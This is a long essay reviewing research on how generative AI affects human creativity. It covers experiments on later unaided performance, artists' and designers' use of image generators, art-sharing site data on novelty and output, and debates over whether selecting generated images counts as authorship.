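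People who had seen AI's ideas did about as well alone as people who had never had help. Those who had seen strategies came up with less original ideas than people without help, and each person's ideas were more alike. The second experiment had a similar result. Its 640 participants worked on three remote-associates puzzles with GPT-4o's answers, with hints or with no help, and then tried two more on their own. The group given hints solved about 11 percentage points fewer of the final puzzles than the group without help (interval 3 to 19 points). The group given answers did not do significantly worse than the group without help.

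Many teachers would predict the opposite, since hints and strategies are supposed to make people think for themselves. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the hints and strategies might have tired people out or made them dependent. Both took more effort to use than ready answers, and the final test came about a minute later, so the experiments may have measured tiredness more than lost ability.

An AI that asks questions may work better. In *Stop Writing for Me* (2026), actors wrote about the characters they were playing with help from an AI that asked questions but did none of the writing. They used more varied vocabulary with the questions than without them. After the AI was gone, they rated their tendency to remember its style of questioning, or to ask themselves similar questions, at 4.87 out of 7. This suggests some of them learned a useful habit, but the score is self-reported and modest,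 less than one point above the middle of the scale.

Research on other kinds of tasks is also divided. In one experiment from *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people worked on reading problems. Once AI was removed, those who had used it gave up on more of the remaining problems and solved 76% of them, compared with 89% for those who hadn't used it. The same happened with mathematics. By contrast, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that some of the gains carried over to a follow-up exercise without AI, and that nobody did worse for having used it. Both tested people in the same session, and neither involved creative work. They show that using AI can help or harm later work without it, probably depending on whether people use it to understand a task or to avoid it.

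These experiments don't show what happens to someone who stops writing her own poems for five years. The slow decline that some people fear would be hard to detect in ten minutes or even a week.

### Artists, designers and the same image generator

*Expertise Elevates AI Usage* (Eisenmann, Karjus and colleagues, 2025) tested whether artists have an advantage over laypeople when both use an image generator. The study compared 50 professional visual artists, who had worked in the field for 22 years on average, with 49 laypeople matched for education. Everyone used the same generator on the same website, without pencils or editing software.

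In one task, participants looked at a picture and wrote a prompt to reproduce it as closely as possible. In the other, they tried to make a picture as different from the original as they could. The generator returned four versions each time, and participants chose the one that best met the goal. The researchers used embeddings to measure how much the generated pictures differed from the original.

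The artists made closer copies in the first task and more distant pictures in the second. They had somewhat more experience with AI, which the researchers controlled for. Artists probably notice more in a picture and know more words for what they see. A prompt like "low sun from the left, long shadows, muted ochres" gives a generator much more detail than "a nice evening landscape".

The experiment shows that prior skill still matters, but it doesn't show whether AI narrows the gap between artists and everyone else. To test that, Eisenmann and colleagues would have needed both groups to draw by hand as well. The gap in hand drawing might have been very large, in which case AI could narrow it greatly and still leave the artists ahead. The result could therefore be consistent with Doshi and Hauser's finding that help from AI brought weaker writers level with stronger ones.

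The creative task also scores only how different a picture is from the original, so someone who is shown a portrait and produces a picture of a traffic jam scores well even if the picture is bad. When the researchers had GPT-4o write the prompts, it matched the artists at copying and did slightly better than their average in the creative task, though it never beat the best people. A layperson who lets a chatbot write the prompt may therefore get some of the artists' advantage without learning to see as they do.

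Trained people don't necessarily make better work with AI, either. In *Creativity in the Age of AI* (Fu, Bin and colleagues, 2024), 36 designers, nearly all under 30, made social media advertisements for a real organisation. Each designer worked once with an image generator in ChatGPT and once without it, in random order. Five experts from the organisation rated the 105 designs without knowing which ones were made with AI.

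The experts found the AI-supported designs more creative and "weirder", but no more useful, attractive or suited to the organisation. They were also more likely to criticise these designs as too busy or oddly composed. Some of the apparent creativity may have come from mistakes that image generators now make less often. If judges mistake strangeness for imagination, they could rate designs made with a newer generator as less creative even when those designs are exactly what the designer wanted.

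Fu and colleagues also gave the designers the alternate uses task after each session. Using AI made no overall difference to their performance, but designers who had never used AI for design came up with more ideas, in more categories, after using it. This is one of the few hints of a benefit that outlasts the tool, but only 12 of the 36 designers were in this group, and they took the test right after the session.

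Experiments on design ideas have produced conflicting results on whether AI helps. A laboratory experiment in *The Double-Edged Roles of Generative AI in the Creative Process* found that AI greatly increased creativity at the ideas stage. *Stimulating or constraining creativity?* found no such benefit in product design, where people who searched the internet did best, followed by people with no help, and the AI group did not outperform either. The comparison with web search is valuable because few people who need an idea today would otherwise work without any help. When an experiment compares AI only with no help, a few minutes of browsing might also provide some of the benefits it finds.

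### Short tasks, older models and paid volunteers

Listing uses for a sponge has little in common with making a scrapbook for a friend. In most of these experiments, researchers chose the subject, set the length and ended the session within half an hour. Doshi and Hauser acknowledge that their writers could not adjust the request or have a conversation with GPT-4, as people do at home, and think this probably led them to underestimate the benefit. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticizes research on diversity for covering only a few combinations of tasks, tools and users.

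College application essays offer a test outside the laboratory. Applicants spend much longer on them than participants spend on laboratory tasks, write about their own lives and have good reason to stand out. The Chinese blogger 不懂经 (2026), in *9.5万大学生和37万高中生的使用数据，暴露了AI 时代真正的分水岭*, describes an analysis of more than 370,000 such essays by Adam Green's team at Georgetown University. After ChatGPT appeared, the essays became more fluent and more likely to get high marks for creativity, but their ideas became more alike. These findings closely match the laboratory results. However, the analysis compares essays over time, so changes in how schools and advisers coach applicants could also have contributed.

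Most of the experiments that named a model used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, all of which OpenAI released by mid-2024. Newer models write better and follow instructions more closely, so they might improve people's work more. In the meta-analysis, however, GPT-4 was associated with smaller gains than GPT-3.5, though the two models' users were doing different tasks. For diversity, it matters more whether newer models give more varied answers, which is still unknown. A better model that offered everyone the same excellent idea would make their work more alike.

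The most serious objection for everyday creativity is that participants in experiments may have little motivation to do good work. Kumar and colleagues paid people $1.57 for about 12 minutes of listing uses for shoes and bottles. A participant may accept whatever AI offers, while someone making a birthday card has a reason to care how it turns out. If so, experiments exaggerate how similar AI makes people's work.

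*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) randomly assigned writers to work with or without AI, and rewarded them for either originality or technical quality. Rewards for originality made the texts more varied, so homogenisation depends partly on what people are trying to do. In Kumar and colleagues' study, AI's ideas were rated almost half a point more original than the volunteers' own on a five-point scale, yet volunteers who saw AI's ideas did no better than those who didn't. The volunteers who saw them apparently preferred to come up with something themselves, although copying would have been easier and would have raised their scores.

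In *Artly* (Rajabli, Wiethoff and Zhang, 2026), 38 digital artists worked on their own unfinished illustrations with a tool that gives feedback on things like anatomy, composition and colour but leaves the drawing to the artist. Most found it helpful for learning, but the most proficient artists wanted more specific advice than it could give. One group could also use image generation to see variations of their own pictures. That group felt more creative afterwards, but paid slightly less attention to the feedback and gave slightly lower ratings for new ideas.

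These artists had something to express, and the tool left them to express it themselves, which is rare in this research. Rajabli and colleagues recruited them through the online network of the first author, a professional artist who teaches digital art, so the artists may have been unusually keen to improve. The researchers also asked them what they thought of the tool, but not whether their next picture was better.

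## Artists who adopted the tools, and the shift from making to selecting

Most laboratory experiments on creativity end within half an hour, while art-sharing sites record what people post over months, on subjects they chose. On these sites, artists who adopted image generators posted more pictures and got more favourites per view, but their pictures became more typical on average. Many artists who did not adopt the tools posted less. Much of the adopters' work also moved from drawing to selecting images, and people disagree about whether selecting makes someone an author.

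### What changed when artists adopted a generator

Zhou and Lee (2024), in *Generative artificial intelligence, human creativity, and art*, analysed more than 4 million artworks by over 53,000 users of one of the largest art-sharing sites, and identified about 5,800 of them as AI adopters. The site encourages people to tag AI-assisted work, so they searched titles and tags for terms such as "Midjourney" and "Stable Diffusion", and added all posts in the site's AI art communities. They dated each artist's adoption from the first known AI post, which nearly always came after May 2022.

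Artists who try AI may already differ from those who don't, so Zhou and Lee measured how much adopters' work changed after adoption and subtracted the change among artists who had not adopted. If adopters went from 10 pictures a month to 18 while the others went from 10 to 11, the estimated effect would be 7 pictures a month.

| Measure | Change after adoption |
|---|---|
| Pictures posted | About 7 more in the first month and 15 more in the second, then a level still above the old one |
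| Favourites per view, two weeks after posting | From 2% to 3% by the sixth month |
| Novelty of subject, average | Fell |
| Novelty of subject, peak | Rose slightly |
| Novelty of visual style, average and peak | Both fell |

Zhou and Lee report that output rose 25% overall, well below the early surge. To score novelty, they used one model to describe each picture's subject in words and another to record its visual features. They used embeddings to measure how far each picture was from those already on the site. A portrait of an elf in a technique nobody had tried would score low for the novelty of its subject and high for the novelty of its visual features.

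Favourites took about three months to rise clearly. Adopters may have needed that time to learn to write requests and choose among the results, but generators were also improving quickly. Counting favourites per view corrects for the size of an artist's audience but not for its tastes. People who browse an AI art community presumably like AI art. In contrast, half of Americans told Pew that they liked a painting less after learning that AI had made it, according to Fortune (2026).

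Artists might also have adopted AI during a burst of enthusiasm. Someone returning to an old hobby could post more and try a generator in the same month, without the generator causing the extra posts. Zhou and Lee ran several checks for this and found no sign that it explained their results. Artists who hid their AI use would have ended up in the comparison group, which would make the estimated effects too small.

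### Why the average can fall while the peak rises

An artist who posts more pictures is more likely to post an unusual one, even if her imagination hasn't changed. Suppose the novelty scores of her pictures follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. If she posts 10 pictures a month, the most novel one will typically score about 65. If she then posts 20 a month and her average drops to 48, the most novel one will typically score about 67.

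The rise in peak novelty was only marginally significant, and it is a little unclear what "peak" means here. Zhou and Lee recorded each picture's average, smallest and largest distance from earlier pictures, so the peak may be the distance to the least similar earlier picture rather than the score of an artist's most novel work.

Zhou, Lee and Gu (2025), in *Who expands the human creative frontier with generative AI*, tested the role of volume more directly. They studied 31,076 creators on a site for hobbyists between August 2021 and December 2023. They represented each picture's subject as a point in a five-dimensional space and computed the smallest convex shape containing all the points, like a rubber band stretched around pins. The pictures at the corners of this shape have the most extreme subjects. The researchers included more than 21,000 fine-art paintings from the start so that old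 subjects wouldn't count as new.

AI users began producing more corner pictures than similar artists after Stable Diffusion 1.5 was released in October 2022. From the launch of Midjourney's first version in February 2022 onwards, they produced on average 2.2% more, but they also posted nearly twice as many pictures overall. When Zhou and colleagues randomly removed about 48% of the AI users' pictures to make output equal, AI users had 2.1% *fewer* corner pictures than the others. AI users produced more corner pictures because they posted more, even though each picture was slightly less likely to be one. The researchers found no evidence that using a generator helped people find novel subjects at a higher rate.

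A 2% loss is too small to call a collapse of imagination. The measure also does not account for a picture's quality, and it can miss new combinations of familiar things, such as Picasso's mixture of Western and African art. It would not capture what a picture of someone's late grandmother in her kitchen means to the family, either.

### Who gained most

Zhou and Lee found that adopters whose subjects became more novel tended to get more favourites per view. The link was strongest among artists whose visual style had been the most unusual before they used AI. But when these artists made their *style* more unusual with AI, their favourites tended to fall. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that thinking of something to depict matters more once software does the drawing.

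Favourites were also spread a little more evenly among adopters, though a few artists still received most of them. Zhou and Lee measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone receives the same number and 1 if one person receives them all. It was 0.794 for adopters, 0.807 for artists who never adopted and 0.824 for future adopters who had not yet started. Only the gap between adopters and future adopters was statistically clear, and it was small.

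The later study found a larger shift in who produced the most novel pictures. Before generators arrived, the top tenth of the artists who later used AI made nearly 35% of their group's most novel pictures. That share grew after Midjourney's release but fell to about 23% by the end of 2023. Among artists who never used AI, the top tenth's share stayed above 30% throughout. Artists who had covered a narrow range of subjects before AI increased their output the most and gained the most from doing so, while those who had covered a wider range posted about as much as before. This supports the view that generators help people who were not already exploring widely, although most of these people made highly novel pictures only occasionally.

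### Artists who did not adopt AI

Kim, Jin and Lee (2026), in *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?*, studied Pixiv, the largest site for art in the style of Japanese comics and animation. In October 2022 the company behind NovelAI launched an image generator that was unusually good at this style. By November, 22% of new illustrations on Pixiv were AI-generated, but only 4% of new comics were, because the generator could not reliably keep a character's hair and clothes the same from panel to panel. Kim and colleagues therefore used comic artists as a comparison group. Relative to them, illustrators already on the site posted 10.1% less after the launch.

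The decline was 14.3% among illustrators who mostly linked their posts to commercial sites and 9.4% among the others, so lost income wasn't the only reason. The most prolific 1% posted about 15% less, while the least active half, who had typically posted about one picture a month or less, posted 7% more. Kim and colleagues suggest that AI may have helped less experienced artists with sketches or details, but they could not observe this.

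The decline was probably due in part to illustrations getting less attention. Bookmarks per illustration fell by roughly 30% relative to comics, and they fell further for characters that AI users often depicted. Illustrators whose usual characters were the most popular with AI users began to draw characters from more series. AI therefore led some people who avoided it to make more kinds of pictures, though they did so to escape competition.

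Some artists stopped contributing to a large stock-image site after it began to accept labelled AI images in December 2022. The site did not accept AI images of subjects involving brands, so Goldberg and Lam (2025), in *Generative AI in Equilibrium*, compared those subjects with the ones where AI was allowed. Where the site allowed AI, the number of artists active each month rose by 88%, while the number working without AI fell by about 23%. The number of new images rose by 78% and sales by 39%, so a typical new image became about a fifth less likely to sell. The remaining artists' non-AI images improved on a measure that predicts sales, which suggests that weaker artists left.

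Goldberg and Lam found that variety increased by 28% to 35%, while novelty fell on the art-sharing site. These findings may be compatible, because Goldberg and Lam measured how far new images were from the average pre-AI image on the same subject. If most new images had moved away from that average in the same direction, they would count as more varied even if they closely resembled one another. Stock images mainly illustrate articles and advertisements, so they are only indirect evidence about hobbies. Buyers' tastes also differ between markets. A marketplace for 3D models told Fortune that its buyers tend to prefer models made by people.

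Artists may also post less as a protest. On the Chinese site Lofter, creators became less active after the site launched its own AI image generator. On another, Graffiti Kingdom, they became more active after it banned AI art, according to *Generative AI, Platform Stances, and Content Creator Behavior*. The Marketing Science Institute's *Adopt AI Too Fast, Lose Your Best Creators* (2026) argues that creators see such decisions as a sign of how much the site will value them. An illustrator who leaves a site in anger may draw as much as before and share the pictures with friends or on other sites. These studies show that artists shared less in particular places, which is weaker evidence that they made less.

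### What selecting consists of

Suppose a retired bus driver wants six pictures of his old route to hang in his hallway.

1. He asks for a 1970s country bus at a stop in the rain, seen from across the road, and gets four versions.
2. He rejects all four because the bus is too clean and the passengers look like models. He rewrites the request several times, and after 40 versions he has two that he likes.
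3. He has the generator correct the colour of the bus, then adds the route number himself in a photo editor.
4. He does the same for five other stops, which leaves him with 12 candidates out of 240 pictures.
5. He chooses one picture of each stop, passing over his favourite because its colours clash with the rest, and hangs them in order from the first bus of the day to the last.

In *The Creativity of Text-to-Image Generation*, Oppenlaender (2022) distinguishes curating individual images from curating a portfolio, which roughly correspond to the second and fifth steps. He sees creativity in the whole process, including what people learn from each other. When he joined Midjourney's community, members typed their requests in shared chat rooms, so everyone could see which words had produced which picture.

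Measured in bits, choosing a finished picture conveys less information than writing a request. Information theory measures a choice among N equally likely options as log₂ N bits, so choosing one picture out of 64 carries 6 bits, the same as choosing one word out of 64 plausible words. The driver's six final choices, each one out of 40, carry about 32 bits in total, and the order of the pictures adds up to 9.5 more. A single request of 20 words, at 6 bits a word, carries 120. By this measure, rejecting pictures contributes most when it leads to a better request or an edit. But bits only measure how many alternatives a choice rules out, not how much it matters, and a small choice such as leaving out a favourite picture can make a whole series coherent.

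Heavy users put a lot of work into the wording of their prompts. For *The Prompt Artists*, Chang, Druga and colleagues (2023) interviewed 11 people at an American technology company who had each generated thousands of images. They had developed recognisable themes, such as origami figures and dresses made of brick. Some searched thesauruses or architecture blogs for words that would produce unusual images. One noticed that the model drew reflections in mirrors incorrectly and made several pieces about the mistake. Others wrote templates with blanks for other people to fill in, and regarded the template as an artwork. These artists worked with early systems that accepted only text, so finding the right word may matter less now.

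Professional designers describe both selecting from generated work and repairing it. In *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands*, five designers who also teach made a brand and advertisements for an invented energy drink, using ChatGPT and DALL-E wherever they could. One said he could test ideas and discard the unworkable ones early. Another combined two generated designs into a logo she liked. A third wanted thin, minimal lettering, kept getting thick letters and finally drew it by hand. The generator also changed a shade of red that one designer had specified.

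People can also select as a group. On Artbreeder, Joel Simon's site, users hold daily "remix parties" in which they start from a single image and build on one another's pictures. *Dynamics of collective creativity in AI art competitions* (Youngblood, Nusz and Simon, 2026) analyses 130,882 pictures from 368 of these parties. As a party went on, the pictures became less novel and drifted towards the portrait style that dominates the site. Unusual pictures received more likes, but users weren't more likely to build on them, and they preferred to build on simpler pictures. The drift towards portraits fits Simon's complaint that generated pictures look alike, but it happened on a site designed for remixing rather than for one-off requests.

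### Whether selecting is authorship

Defenders of AI art compare it to photography and collage. A photographer also presses a button, takes many frames and keeps a few, and a collage artist works with pictures that other people made. Some of the scholars whom Chang and colleagues discuss compare the generator to a camera and regard it as an artist's tool.

Photography is an imperfect comparison because a camera doesn't invent what is in front of it, and the photographer decides where to stand and when to press the button. Ted Chiang objects that with a short prompt, nobody has decided on most of the details. Collage is a closer match for the designer who merged two logos, because she chose the parts and how to join them.

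Selecting a picture doesn't always make someone its author. Oppenlaender typed song lyrics, single letters and emojis into several generators and got surprising, high-quality pictures, which anyone who can copy a lyric could do. Someone who pastes in a lyric might get a picture as attractive as the bus driver's, but only the driver can explain why the bus is dirty. It makes more sense to ask how much of a picture a person decided than whether AI art in general has authors.

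There is good evidence that results depend on who uses the generator. Eisenmann and colleagues found that professional artists got more out of an image generator than laypeople did, and Zhou and Lee found that adopters did better when they found more novel subjects. On average, though, the pictures Zhou and Lee's adopters published became less novel, while favourites per view rose by half. Adopters seem to have chosen, or learned to make, pictures that people like rather than selecting for originality. Zhou and Lee did not see the rejected pictures, so they can't tell whether people filtered out the strange ones or the generator seldom produced any.

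People's sense of authorship seems to depend on how much control they have. Rajabli and colleagues, summarising earlier research, report that artists who use one-shot generators can feel disconnected from the process because they lack control over it. The designers in *Expert Eyes, Machine Hands* enjoyed seeing loose ideas turn into polished images but felt frustrated when the software did not follow their instructions. One concluded, "this is still just another Canva image", referring to a popular site for ready-made designs. The prompt artists seemed to feel more pride and ownership, since some ran image searches to check that nobody had already made something similar. But they had chosen to spend many hours on the activity, so people who felt no attachment to their pictures had probably stopped long before.

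Researchers could better measure people's sense of ownership by asking them, a month after they made a picture, whether they would sign it and which parts they had decided on. They could compare people who took the first version with people who made many changes. If the sense of ownership rises with the number of changes, tools that make editing easy would do more for self-expression than tools that produce a better first version.

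### Whether selecting builds skill and style

Critics argue that selecting removes the practice through which people acquire skill and a personal style. Their best evidence from the field is the fall in visual novelty. An artist with a consistent but unusual style would still score high on novelty, because her own earlier pictures are a tiny part of the collection that researchers compare her work with. Falling scores therefore suggest that adopters moved towards a common look. Zhou and Lee point to the add-on models that people share online for reliably producing a particular style. Zhou and colleagues think these models also helped people explore niche subjects after Stable Diffusion's release. The add-ons may therefore have made pictures more varied in subject but less varied in style.

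Selecting could still build skill if it led people to take up drawing, but few newcomers on Pixiv appeared to do so in the first months. Those who joined after NovelAI's launch and posted mainly AI illustrations uploaded about 15 pictures a month, only about 1% of them made without AI. Some may have kept their drawings private or posted them from another account. The data end in March 2023, too early to show whether anyone started drawing after a year of using AI.

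Selecting is a skill that people can practise. The prompt artists had clearly learned a lot about words and about the habits of a particular model, and the delayed rise in favourites is consistent with learning too. But part of that knowledge loses its value whenever a new model replaces the old one, while someone who has learned to draw hands can draw them with any pencil. Selecting well also seems to depend partly on experience of making. The designer who rejected the fat lettering could draw a better version because he had learned lettering by hand. A beginner might have noticed that something was wrong but been unable to say what it was or fix it.

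This affects beginners most, because a teenager who selects pictures instead of drawing them may never learn the traditional skills that senior designers already have. Rajabli and colleagues cite research in which novice designers embraced generative AI more enthusiastically than senior ones, who worried that people would lose those skills.

### Amateurs and professionals

Established professional artists have largely resisted the shift. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) surveyed 378 verified professionals and found that most were strongly opposed to using generative AI. Many described pressure from clients, bosses or colleagues to use it, along with more stress and fewer jobs. Adobe found that 86% of creators use such tools, but it surveyed mainly younger, emerging creators. Opposition may also soften or harden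 over time. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025), a five-year study of Chinese digital painters, describes how their relationship with AI kept changing with their circumstances and professional position.

Hobbyists who already drew seldom switched to AI. Fewer than 0.5% of Pixiv's existing creators made it their main tool. Zhou and Lee classed about 11% of the artists they studied as adopters, but a single AI-assisted post was enough to count.

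Newcomers made about 90% of the AI-generated posts on Pixiv. Kim and colleagues counted 23,145 new illustrators who mainly posted AI pictures, or about one in six of all new illustrators in the six months after NovelAI's launch. They did not seem to lose interest faster than others. They were active for an average of 1.9 months in that period, compared with 1.6 for newcomers who didn't rely on AI. This is some of the most direct evidence that generators brought new people into a creative community, but we don't know how many of them had never drawn before and how many were experienced artists who had opened a separate account for AI work.

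Even amateurs often spend ten minutes or more at a time on the tools. Chang and colleagues also surveyed 161 users of image generators at the same technology company, 79% of whom said they used them out of curiosity. About half typically spent between ten minutes and an hour per session, and another 20% spent longer. Ten minutes is enough for several rounds of revising and rejecting. But these were technology workers in chat groups and mailing lists about image generation, so they were probably keener than most people. Artbreeder's remixers are also a small and devoted group. In the half of the parties that Youngblood and colleagues analysed in detail, 780 people made about 65,000 pictures, an average of 83 each.

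The typical ChatGPT user probably selects much less. OpenAI's totals suggest that users who generate images make about a dozen a week. At that rate, the bus driver would need 20 weeks to generate his 240 pictures.
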